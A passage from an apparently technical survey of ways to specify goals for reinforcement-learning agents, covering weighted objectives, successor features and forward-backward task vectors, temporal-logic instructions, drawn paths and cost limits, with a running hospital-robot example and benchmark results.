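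Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains one model on the weighted sum. Their example is a question about which animals someone can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it also recommends checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

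The choice of weights during training matters a great deal. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness it left the model with a narrow range of behaviour. Drawing weights near the extremes restored a wider range. MAESTRO chooses weights automatically by testing the current model and training more often on the weights where it performs worst. In one comparison, it took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models, and its outcomes were at least as good.

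MAESTRO has the same limit as the hospital robot because it trains on a weighted sum. If full answers and refusals scored like R1 and R3, and careful answers like R2, training would favour full answers or refusals at every weighting. At equal weights, a model could give each half the time. The hunting example suggests that careful answers can score better than R2, but the weights alone don't guarantee it.

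Evenly spaced weights don't guarantee evenly spaced outcomes either, so a slider set to 50% may not give a result halfway between the extremes. In *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026), outcomes on a language-model alignment task moved irregularly as the linear weights changed. *SURF* (2026) chooses weights that spread the outcomes evenly along the front.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that varying the weights during training gave better trade-offs in fewer steps than keeping them fixed. It attributes the weakness of fixed weights to fronts that bend inwards. This is compatible with the proof in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that the average outcomes of stochastic policies form a convex shape, with no inward bends. The proof covers all possible policies, while a particular network can represent and learn only some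 of them. The training algorithm sets the changing weights, so they improve the model without adding to what a user can request.

A weight on harmlessness is also a weight on one reward model's scores. Lee and colleagues rescored the existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, which suggests that it had fitted the original reward models more than the qualities they were meant to measure.

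Weights cannot add an objective, but a language model can sometimes follow a new one named in its prompt. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prompt to name another pair. The model covered most of a new front, with four to five times the range of the original model given the same prompts. The name and description in the prompt introduced the new objective, and the weights only set its share. Helpfulness appeared in both pairs, so only one objective was new, and the model could already have learned about that one from ordinary text. A robot policy that receives only a list of numbers cannot be given a new objective by name.

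## Successor-feature weights and task vectors

A policy that takes weights on speed and quiet cannot be given a third objective after training. A *successor-feature* policy instead takes a list of weights, called the *task vector*, on general features of the robot's situation, such as being indoors, standing near a bed or driving over a wet tile. If there is a wet-tile feature, the staff can keep the robot off freshly mopped floors by giving that feature a negative weight, even if nobody planned for this objective during training.

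### From features to values

For target states, φ(s) was the goal that state s achieves. Here φ(s) is a list of d numbers, one per feature, and the reward is their weighted sum:

r(s) = φ(s)·w = φ₁(s)w₁ + … + φ_d(s)w_d.

The weights can have either sign and need not sum to one. Under a fixed policy, the value of taking action a in state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Since w is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

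Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)·w] = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The entries of ψ(s, a) are the *successor features*, the expected discounted totals of each feature after the action. They depend on the building and on how the robot behaves, but not on the reward, so a new reward needs only a new w.

Suppose the robot is in the lobby and has two features, one for being in the ward and one for being in the yard. Turning left gives expected feature totals of (6, 1), and turning right gives (0, 9). With a penalty for the ward, w = (−1, 0), left is worth −6 and right is worth 0, so the robot turns right. If the staff want to keep it out of the yard instead, they set w = (0, −1). Left is then worth −1 and right is worth −9, so the robot turns left.

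These totals assume that the robot behaves as before after the first turn, but a new reward may call for different moves later on too. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to handle this. One is to store several policies with their successor features and, at each step, take the action with the highest value under any of them. With accurate successor features, this does at least as well as the best stored policy, but it can fall short of the optimum if none of them suits the new reward. The other is to make w an input to the network:

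π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w)·w.

Training draws many task vectors at random, and the network learns the feature totals that result from acting well under each one. At run time the user enters a single task vector, w.

With weighted sums, there can still be routes that no choice of weights makes best. If the only features were speed and quiet, no w would make R2 the best route. But if there is also a feature for a doorway that only R2 passes through, a large enough weight on it selects R2.

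### Fitting the task vector to a reward

Learned features rarely have names, so a user can't usually set the weights by hand. Instead, the user writes a reward function and scores a sample of recorded states with it. A program then finds the task vector that best reproduces those scores, usually by least squares:

w = argmin E[(φ(s)·w − r(s))²].

The *feature span* is the set of rewards that some task vector reproduces exactly. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that an optimal policy is guaranteed only for rewards in this span.

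On the map with 1,000 squares, target states give only 1,000 possible rewards, while 50 features give a 50-dimensional family of rewards, including prohibitions and trade-offs. But rewards on this map have 1,000 dimensions, and the other 950 don't affect the input, so many different rewards share each task vector.

### Learning the features

Someone still has to choose the features or a way to learn them. Di Ventura and colleagues call this "the curse of φ", because training the features on a separate objective does not ensure that they suit the rewards people later ask for.

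*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features together with the predictions. They start from M(s, a, x), the expected discounted number of visits to state x after action a in state s. Two networks, F and B, approximate it as

M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, w)·B(x) ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the share of the recorded data that comes from x. The value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, x) r(x) over all states, so

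Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, w)·Σₓ ρ(x) B(x) r(x) = F(s, a, w)·w.

The task vector is therefore the average of B(x) r(x) over the recorded states. If the approximation were exact, the policy would be optimal for every reward, with no assumption about the span. But on a finite map, an exact approximation needs as many features as states. With 50 features for 1,000 squares, some different rewards still share a task vector.

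Di Ventura and colleagues compared the methods in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to compute every error exactly. With more features, the successor-feature methods could reproduce more rewards, and their reward error eventually vanished, but universal successor features predicted totals less accurately. Forward-backward representations had no separate reward error, but they lost value because F and B reproduced the visits imperfectly. The total error was similar for all the methods.

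Features can also cover less than their number suggests. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features by predicting the next state in compressed form. During training, the features of different states grew more alike, which shrinks their span. They added a penalty that keeps the features distinct, and the resulting policies matched or outperformed those from more complex methods.

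Features also depend on the rewards assumed in training. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) analyzes an extreme case with only one feature, a weak discount, and a robot that can reach any state and stay there. If the assumed rewards follow a bell-shaped distribution over all states, then with the best feature, the policy goes to whichever of two particular states has the higher reward, and rewards elsewhere don't affect it. If the assumed rewards are only for reaching single destinations, one feature can be enough to distinguish them all. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward types, though it is unclear how much this helps.

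### A penalty in the lift

Suppose the hospital robot has two features. The corridor and the lift share the features (1, 0), and the yard and the store room share (0, 1). The staff now want a penalty of 1 for each step in the lift and none elsewhere. Every task vector gives the corridor and the lift the same reward, w₁, so the least-squares fit has to compromise between 0 and −1. With equal amounts of data from the two places, it minimises

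w₁² + (w₁ + 1)²,

which gives w₁ = −0.5. With nine corridor samples for every lift sample, it minimises 9w₁² + (w₁ + 1)², which gives −0.1. The second weight is zero in both cases.

If this penalty were the whole reward, −0.5 and −0.1 would lead to the same behaviour, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. The size matters once the penalty competes with something else. Suppose each step also reduces the reward by 0.2 for the time it takes. The two features can express this reduction exactly. The table compares three trips to the kitchen, ignoring discounting.

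| Trip | True cost | Cost with w₁ = −0.5 for the penalty | Cost with w₁ = −0.1 for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps in the corridor | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Four steps in the corridor, one in the lift | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Eight steps through the yard and store room | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With equal data, the robot avoids both the corridor and the lift and takes the long way round. With mostly corridor data, it barely avoids the lift. If someone blocks the all-corridor trip, it takes the lift even though going outside would be better.

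The correct ranking puts the outdoor trip between the two indoor ones. No task vector can produce this ranking, because both indoor trips have the same feature totals, (5, 0), and always tie.

With equal data, a penalty of 1 in the corridor alone would also give w₁ = −0.5, so the policy receives the same input for both ends. Ollivier proves that the best policy for such an input maximises the average of all the rewards that share it. If rewards in different places are unrelated, this average is the fitted reward, here −0.5 in both places. Least squares therefore gives good average performance over many possible rewards, but the staff want good performance on one particular reward.

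If the reward had penalized both the corridor and the lift, the fitted weight would be −1 with any mix of samples. As Ollivier notes, the data affect the fitted weights only for rewards outside the span of the features. An engineer can therefore check the features by fitting the same reward to two differently weighted samples. If the task vectors differ noticeably, the features are probably missing something the reward depends on.

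### How much value a poor fit can lose

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a bound on the loss. Let r be the true reward and r̂ = φ·w the fitted one. Let Δr be the difference between them, and ΔM the difference in expected discounted visits between the best policy for r̂ and the best policy for r. Then

lost value ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞.

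‖Δr‖∞ is the largest reward error in any state. ‖ΔM‖₁ is the sum of the differences in visits over all states, for the starting state where this sum is largest. The proof relies on the chosen policy being the best one under r̂, so that policy can lose under r only where the fitted reward is wrong and the two policies' visits differ.

In the example with equal data, the largest reward error is 0.5. The robot takes eight outdoor steps instead of five corridor steps, a difference of 13 visits, so the bound is 6.5. The actual loss is 0.6. With mostly corridor data, the largest reward error is 0.9. If the robot breaks the tie by taking the lift trip instead of the corridor trip, only two visits differ, so the bound is 1.8. The actual loss is 1.

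The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so even a badly wrong fitted reward causes no loss when it leads to the right visits. Least squares reduces only the reward error, and its fit can be poor on a few valuable states because the many ordinary ones get most of the weight.

### A better way to fit

Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares solution w_LS and divides the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. It then adjusts w in small steps to reduce

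log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·w) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·w) + λE[(φ(s)·w − φ(s)·w_LS)²].

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. The third keeps all the fitted rewards close to the least-squares ones. A small λ works better when few states have a reward, and a large λ when most do. The adjustment takes 500 steps, which ran in less than 1.5 seconds on the two benchmarks where Tu and colleagues timed it. It relies on the assumption that rewards which rank states similarly lead to similar visits. They describe this as an empirical observation and have not proved it.

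The tests of BLS used five mazes and four object-handling tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots. The table gives average success rates for five ways of learning features, with the policy receiving either the simulator's exact measurements or camera images.

| Feature method | Measurements: least squares | Measurements: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
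| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

All the averages rose, but BLS did worse than least squares in 8 of the 45 combinations of task and feature method that used measurements. Success at moving a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3% with ICVF features, and success in one of the large mazes fell from 51.5% to 45.7% with forward-backward features. The largest gain was on the single cube with TD-JEPA features, from 20.3% to 55.9%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

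Another test varied the number of features in one maze while keeping the number of scored states fixed. When the number of features rose from 50 to 500, the success rate fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with least squares, but only from 87.7% to 79.6% with BLS. A good task vector therefore still existed with 500 features, but least squares did not find it.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) instead searches the network's learned policies for a task vector with a higher estimated return. In Tu and colleagues' comparison on forward-backward features, its average success was 40.2%, about the same as least squares. But on a task with several household objects, it raised success from 7.6% to 33.5%, while BLS reached only 9.6%. Someone with time to test can therefore try more than one method for each new reward. Other methods update the task vector from new experience.

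If the new end is a single target state, a reward function may be unnecessary. Tu and colleagues tested whether a simulated humanoid could reach 50 target poses. Least squares succeeded in 14.4% of trials, and using B of the target pose directly as the task vector succeeded in 50.0%. BLS raised this slightly, to 51.6%. On the nine OGBench tasks with HILP features, BLS, which can also be used with other rewards, averaged 39.1%, close to the 37.7% average of a policy trained specifically to reach target states. The specialised policy was better at some of the object-handling tasks.

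### What better fitting cannot repair

In the lift example, BLS would put the lift in N and everything else in G. Its first two terms always get smaller as w₁ falls, so it would correct the fit that barely avoids the lift, but it would also make the robot avoid the corridor. The designer needs to add a feature that differs between the two places, and the policy then has to learn to predict that feature's totals.

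Ollivier discusses another solution, letting the features depend on the reward. The system computes a rough first task vector, uses it to choose a second set of features, and fits a second vector to those. In the hospital, the first vector might show that something indoors matters, and the second set of features might then distinguish the lift from the corridor. Earlier work proved that two such levels can in principle express any dependence of the input on the reward. The designer still has to build this two-level scheme into the policy before training.

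Gaps in the data are a separate problem. Jeen removed every leftward move from simulated maze recordings, then tested a forward-backward policy on two different destinations. The policy overestimated the value of the moves it had never seen and reached neither destination. A version that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions reached both. Both destinations were valid inputs, so a better task vector would not have solved the problem.

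### Ends that depend on how visits are spread

A reward gives each visit a fixed score, but some ends depend on how visits are divided. Suppose two corridors, a and b, lead to the pharmacy, and the staff want the robot to use them equally to spread the wear on the floor. Whether another trip along a helps depends on which corridor the robot has used more.

Such ends can be functions of the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. An ordinary return is a weighted sum of these values, and a *general utility* is any differentiable function f of them.

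*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) shows with one state and two actions why forward-backward policies can fail on such ends. The utility in this example is the entropy of the occupancy measure, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the robot uses both actions equally. A forward-backward policy can satisfy all its training conditions by always taking the action with the larger reward. Every task vector then gives a policy with an entropy of 0, although an even split would have an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If the rewards were equal, the even split would be one of the best policies, but nothing in training would favor it.

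Soft FB adds a bonus during training for choosing actions at random. The ideal policy then takes actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where Q includes future bonuses. When rewards are equal, the bonus makes an even split between actions the best choice.

The bonus also makes every other mixture available. A policy π that gives every action some chance is optimal when the reward is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), because the reward and bonus then add up to zero for π and fall below zero for any other policy by a measure of how far it departs from π. For a 70–30 split between two corridors, the rewards are log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20, and taking exponentials gives back 0.7 and 0.3.

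Bagatella and colleagues use this to prove that some task vector comes as close as anyone likes to the best value of any general utility. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the best policy for f, and with a small probability α replace its action by one chosen uniformly at random. Every action now has some chance, so Soft FB includes the new policy.
2. The action probabilities in any state change by at most 2α in total, so the occupancy measure changes by at most 2α/(1 − γ).
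3. Since f is continuous, a small enough α makes the loss as small as anyone likes.

The theorem assumes exact training and enough features to represent every policy. It also proves only that a good task vector exists, so Soft FB must search for it. The user supplies f, and the program draws 1,024 task vectors at random, estimates the occupancy measure for each, and keeps the one with the highest f. The vector's length now matters, because vectors near zero give nearly random behaviour and those close to the maximum length of one give nearly deterministic behaviour.

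Soft FB can also state the corridor task that defeated Markov rewards, in which the robot should go out by one corridor and come back by the other. If M is the occupancy measure, one suitable utility is

f = [M(kitchen, a) − M(kitchen, b)] · [M(pharmacy, b) − M(pharmacy, a)].

It is positive and equal for the two policies that use different corridors, and negative and equal for the two that use the same corridor both ways.

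### How well the search works

Bagatella and colleagues first used an environment in which a point agent chooses a position on a plane and stays there. The table gives scores scaled so that 1 is the best possible or expected value. In both columns, a separate generative model estimates the occupancy measures.

| End | Forward-backward | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate an expert that varies its position | 0.77 | 0.83 |
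| Visit positions as evenly as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Be at the goal as much as possible, but less than 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The last row limits the average over runs rather than each run. A policy that always goes to the same place is at the goal either all the time or never, so it scores nothing. Soft FB can go to the goal on some runs and elsewhere on others, but its score has a margin of error of 0.52 over three training runs. A hard limit is also not differentiable, so the theorem covers only smoothed versions.

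How well the search works depends on how accurate its estimates are. Without the separate model, Soft FB estimates occupancy measures from F and B, and its score on the last row drops to zero. Across seven kinds of end, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.48 with the estimates from F and B and 0.99 with the separate model.

On four harder simulated tasks, three with walking or running robots and one with a point in a maze, Soft FB was much better at spreading its states and actions and at imitating an expert whose actions varied randomly. For a two-legged walker, the estimated entropy rose from 9.86 to 18.01. But when the end was to move fast in one direction while keeping average velocity within a limit, the margins of error overlapped on all four tasks. On the walker, even a randomly chosen forward-backward policy scored about as well as Soft FB (0.13 compared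 with 0.17). Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be good enough for some of these ends, and that Soft FB may not learn a wide enough range of policies in practice. The experiments support using Soft FB for varied behavior and imitation more than for ends with limits.

### Ends that need memory

Suppose the staff want the robot to alternate between corridors a and b from trip to trip. A robot that picks its first corridor at random and then alternates uses each corridor with probability one half on every trip. So does a robot that flips a coin each time. If the state doesn't record the last corridor, both robots have the same occupancy measure, so they score the same under every general utility.

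The policy can't alternate, because it chooses each action from the current state alone. The theorem for Soft FB has the same restriction, since it compares a policy only with other memoryless policies.

When a task must be done in order, a robot can fail often if its state omits what it has already done. Suppose the robot starts in the lobby, with the tray room to the left and the kitchen to the right, and should collect the trays and then go straight to the kitchen. If the state is only its position, the lobby looks the same before and after it collects the trays. If it turns left with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If the state also includes a flag for having the trays, the robot can turn left before collecting them and right afterward, and succeed every time.

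The designer has to add the flag before training, just as for target states. A network that remembers recent observations is more general, but its output has to go to every part of the system. Jeen added noise to the observations of a forward-backward policy and found that noise in the input to B made the system misidentify the task, while noise in the input to F and the policy separately made it misidentify the state. An end that involves history likewise depends on both parts, because B needs the history to distinguish a run with the trays from one without them, and the policy needs it to choose which way to turn.

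## Temporal logic, path sketches and cost limits

A flag such as "has the trays" lets a policy follow an end that depends on history, but the designer must choose the flag before training. With temporal logic, the user writes a formula at run time, and a program derives from it what the robot must remember. A path drawn over the camera image and a limit on a run's cost are two other formats that also describe how to do a task.

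### Four operators

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes sequences of states. Its smallest parts are *propositions*, facts that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the ward". Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four operators about time:

- *Next*, X p: p is true at the next step.
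- *Eventually*, F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- *Always*, G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- *Until*, p U q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

"Not ward until kitchen" is then

¬ward U kitchen.

R1 makes this formula false because it passes through the ward first. R2 and R3 both make it true, so the formula cannot rank them. It also doesn't restrict what happens after the robot arrives, so the robot may cross the ward on its way back. The formula F kitchen ∧ G ¬ward rules that out as well.

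Small differences between formulas matter. F (trays ∧ F kitchen) requires the robot to collect the trays and then reach the kitchen, but it allows an earlier visit to the kitchen without them. To prevent that visit, the staff have to add ¬kitchen U trays. For a patrol, they can write GF kitchen ∧ GF pharmacy, which requires the robot to keep returning to both places forever.

### From a formula to an automaton

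A program can translate any LTL formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state as propositions become true. The automaton for "not ward until kitchen" has three states.

| Current state | Robot enters the ward | Robot enters the kitchen | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Failed | Done | Under way |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The usual automaton for LTL is a Büchi automaton, which marks some states as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. Here "done" is accepting, and reaching it once is enough because the automaton never leaves it. In a patrol, the automaton returns to an accepting state each time the robot has visited both places.

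The automaton's state serves the same purpose as the "has the trays" flag, so a policy that receives it along with the robot's position can do things in the required order.

With a single fixed formula, a designer can train a separate policy for each state of the automaton. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that this doesn't work for new formulas, because their automata have states that did not appear in training. A method for following new formulas has to translate those states into inputs the policy can handle.

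### Reach-avoid pairs

In GenZ-LTL, a method from Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, the policy's input is a *reach-avoid pair*, which consists of one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid. At run time the method works as follows:

1. Build the automaton for the formula.
2. Search for paths from its current state to a loop that contains an accepting state.
3. List what would move the automaton one step along such a path, and what would push it off all of them. Each item in the first list, combined with the whole second list, makes a pair.
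4. Give the policy the pair with the best predicted outcome, and repeat when the automaton changes state.

Suppose the robot must collect the trays before entering the kitchen and must never enter the ward. The policy first receives "reach the trays, avoid the ward and the kitchen". Once the robot has the trays, the policy receives "reach the kitchen, avoid the ward".

Training draws a random pair, rewards the policy for reaching the target, and then draws another, so it needs no formulas. A new formula combines familiar pairs in a new way.

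Earlier methods mostly discouraged violations with a negative reward, which a large enough gain can outweigh. If crossing the ward costs 5 points and the time saved is worth 6, the best policy crosses it. Guo and colleagues instead define a function h that is positive in states the robot must avoid and at most zero elsewhere, and train a second value function,

V_h(s) = maxₜ h(sₜ),

for the worst violation still to come from state s. Wherever some behaviour keeps V_h at or below zero, training maximises the return among such behaviours only. Where a violation is unavoidable, training makes it as small as possible.

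Sometimes the robot cannot reach the chosen target, so GenZ-LTL sets a time limit somewhat above the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. When time runs out, it switches to another target from the same automaton state. Guo and colleagues tested this with a formula that allowed either a spot both blue and green or a magenta region, on maps where blue and green never overlapped. The earlier methods got stuck trying to reach the impossible spot, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta. If no alternative is left, the method reports failure, although a different choice earlier in the run might have succeeded.

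### How well it follows new formulas

The experiments used two simulated environments. LetterWorld is a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. In ZoneEnv, a small robot uses distance sensors to steer among coloured regions. The table shows the average success rate over four formulas for GenZ-LTL and three earlier methods. GCRL-LTL picks a chain of subgoals with a heuristic, DeepLTL gives the policy the whole chain, and RAD-embeddings gives it a learned summary of the automaton.

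| Formulas | GCRL-LTL | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, simpler | 87% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 65% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
| ZoneEnv, simpler | 88% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 70% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

The earlier methods' performance drops more on the complex formulas because those formulas produce chains or automata unlike the ones the methods were trained on. GenZ-LTL receives only one pair at a time, so a longer formula doesn't give it an unfamiliar input.

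GenZ-LTL's training objective includes a hard constraint, but the trained robot still sometimes violates it. Guo and colleagues tested endless tasks in ZoneEnv, with runs ten times as long as a training episode. GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden region in 3 to 7% of runs, compared with 13 to 39% for DeepLTL.

A later benchmark, *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), added a simulated arm with seven joints that had to move its gripper through coloured regions in a required order. GenZ-LTL succeeded in nearly every run, both on formulas like those in training and on new ones. The task involved no grasping, so it did not test whether the arm could handle objects.

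### When one step is not enough

Giving the policy only the current pair hides the rest of the formula. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, demonstrate the problem with two rooms that a robot enters by one-way conveyor belts. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is either "parcel, then hammer" or "parcel, then wrench". A method that works on one subgoal at a time gives the policy the same input, "parcel", for both tasks, so the policy has to guess the room and succeeds at most half the time.

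Jackermeier and colleagues measured the effect in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple region makes all the green ones disappear. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49%, 65% and 51% of runs. Their own method, StructLTL, which passes the policy the whole sequence of subgoals with the current one weighted most heavily, succeeded in 92 to 94%. However, StructLTL's successful runs were longer than GenZ-LTL's on all eight finite tasks in this environment.

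Working through the whole automaton can also take too long. Abate and colleagues tested DeepLTL on a family of formulas whose automata averaged 1,072 states, and it failed to choose even one action within ten minutes. Their method, SemLTL, labels each state with the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied and builds a state only when the robot reaches it. It built about seven states per run and succeeded in 91% of runs. SemLTL also solved the conveyor task, because its input includes the propositions that will matter after the current one.

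Automata grow even faster when several robots share a task. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) extends LTL with shorthand for team rules, such as requiring one robot to inspect an area before another enters, or allowing at most two to work on an object at once. The automaton for a whole team's formula averaged 99 states with three robots and 1,789 with five, and was too large to build with ten. SpecMAGIC avoids building this automaton by sampling compatible combinations of the robots' separate subgoals, which GenZ-LTL policies then carry out. Teams of three succeeded in 94% of runs on familiar kinds of formula and 89% on longer ones.

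### Detectors, combinations and degrees

All of these methods depend on a *labelling function*, a detector that reports which propositions are true in each state, and someone has to supply it before training. If no detector recognises a freshly mopped floor, the staff can still write "G ¬mopped", but the automaton cannot register a violation and the policy has never learned to avoid one. SpecRLBench lists new propositions among the problems researchers have barely explored. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case where the policy has to learn without ready-made detectors, and finds only one earlier method that does this and also handles new tasks.

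A partial remedy is to give propositions adjustable parameters. In *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), a proposition can be "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)", with the coordinates filled in at run time. If the hospital robot had learned a proposition "within a metre of (x, y)", the staff could enter the coordinates of a wet patch and forbid the robot to go near it, without a water detector. They would have to know where the patch was, and the designer would still have to choose the type of proposition in advance. Cloete and colleagues tested this on simulated drones, a four-legged robot and an arm that moves cubes. The arm almost never succeeded until they added a training signal for getting closer to each subgoal, which raised its success rates to 76–97%.

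Another difficulty is the number of possible pairs. If a robot can be in only one of n places at a time, it can have any of them as its target and any selection of the others to avoid, which gives

n · 2ⁿ⁻¹

pairs. Four places give 32 pairs, 12 give 24,576, and 20 give more than ten million. If several propositions can be true at once, the number grows faster still.

GenZ-LTL simplifies the problem by discarding the names of the places. Instead of separate sensor readings for every colour, the policy receives one set of distances to the target and one set to the nearest thing it must avoid, so the network cannot distinguish avoiding green from avoiding blue. This works only if the sensors give the same kind of reading for every proposition. The method did not apply in a simulated warehouse that Jackermeier and colleagues built, where propositions included carrying a crate or a vase as well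 as being in a region.

Even with perfect detectors, a plain formula can only be satisfied or violated. R2 and R3 both satisfy "not ward until kitchen", but GenZ-LTL's discounted reward favours R2 at both noon and midnight because it is faster. To get R3, the staff would need another proposition, such as "louder than 50 decibels", and a formula that forbids it. Each loudness threshold would need its own detector or an adjustable parameter. As with a flag, once a formula is violated, the policy has no guidance on what to do next until someone sends a new formula.

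Some temporal logics score how strongly a run satisfies a formula. Cloete and colleagues note that these logics need an accurate measure for every proposition, and that training on the score favours a wide average margin over a high chance of satisfying the formula. The margin also might not measure what the user cares about. For "not ward", it would probably be the distance from the ward, but a route far from the ward can still be noisy.

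### Paths drawn over the camera image

A person who wants a robot arm to move around a vase can also draw the route. RT-Trajectory, which Jiayuan Gu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early robot policy that takes such a drawing as its goal. They made the training drawings by relabelling recorded demonstrations. A program traced the gripper's path across the camera image, and the policy learned to reproduce the movement from the trace. Colours along the line show the order of the movement and, in one version, its height. Small circles mark where the gripper closes and opens. At run time, a person or another program can draw the line.

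Later systems use paths to communicate between two models or between a model and its user. In HAMSTER (2025), a vision-language model draws a rough path and a separate policy follows it. MolmoAct (2025) predicts a path before the robot moves, and a user can replace that path by drawing another.

A sketch can select behaviour that other formats cannot. No weighting of speed and quiet can select R2, but if the hospital robot accepted a line drawn on a floor plan, the user could select R2 by drawing along it. The user doesn't need a name or a detector for the places along the way.

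However, a line leaves much of the movement unspecified. Wiping a table gently and scrubbing it hard can produce the same line. Colours can show that the gripper should be halfway along the line when half the time has passed, but not whether the whole movement should take ten seconds or a minute. A 2D line without height information also fits many 3D paths.

A drawn path also doesn't show why the user chose it. A line that bends around the ward could mean "don't disturb the patients", "avoid the wet floor by the door" or "this way is shorter". The reason matters only if something, such as a trolley, blocks the line, because the best detour depends on it. The robot also has to follow every bend, including those the user drew carelessly. The line applies to one trip in one layout, while "G ¬ward" covers every trip.

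### Limits on cost

The last of these formats sets a limit on harm instead of specifying a route. Alongside the reward, each step has a *safety cost*, such as one for every noisy second. If J_r is a policy's expected total reward and J_g its expected total cost, the aim is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ b.

The goal input is the limit b or a target derived from it, so the user can tighten the limit without retraining. Any policy that keeps noise below the limit is acceptable, and the fastest of these is best. A weight on quiet would instead set how much speed to trade for a given reduction in noise.

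The *constrained decision transformer*, an extension of Decision Transformer, is one such policy. It takes a target reward and a target cost, and subtracts from each what the run has accumulated so far, as with the energy budget of the simulated drones. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the policy's actual cost often differed from the target. On some tasks the cost went over the target, and on others it stayed so far below that the policy gave up reward unnecessarily.

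They proved that, if the environment is nearly deterministic and the recordings cover the target, the error consists mainly of a small bias and a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as much data halves that term. The term also varies smoothly with the targets, so a few measurements at some targets give information about nearby ones.

Their method, PLS, makes use of this. It leaves the trained network alone and searches for the pair of targets that gives the best result within the limit:

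1. Start from a cautious pair of targets known to be safe.
2. Run the policy, measure its reward and cost, and fit a statistical model that predicts both for other targets, with margins of error.
3. Add a new pair to the safe set only if its cost would stay within the limit on a pessimistic estimate.
4. Try the most uncertain safe pairs first. Once little uncertainty is left, look for the pair with the highest reward.

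Suppose the limit is 20 noisy seconds. At a target of 10 seconds, the pessimistic estimate of the actual noise is 12 seconds, and raising the target by one second adds at most two seconds of noise. Targets up to 14 seconds are safe to try, since 12 + 2 × 4 = 20.

Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated movement tasks with a cost limit of 20, and its average cost stayed within the limit on all nine. The same kind of network, given the limit directly as its target cost, exceeded it on two tasks, reaching 2.23 times the limit on one and 1.12 times on the other. On the first of these, PLS reduced the cost to 0.77 times the limit, while the scaled reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. CCAC, an earlier method designed to adapt to different limits, exceeded the limit on five tasks.

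A user of PLS can change the limit without retraining the network, but the program may need more trial runs to find suitable targets. The guarantee also depends on the statistical model, and Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe trials can occur because an accurate model is not always available.

### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

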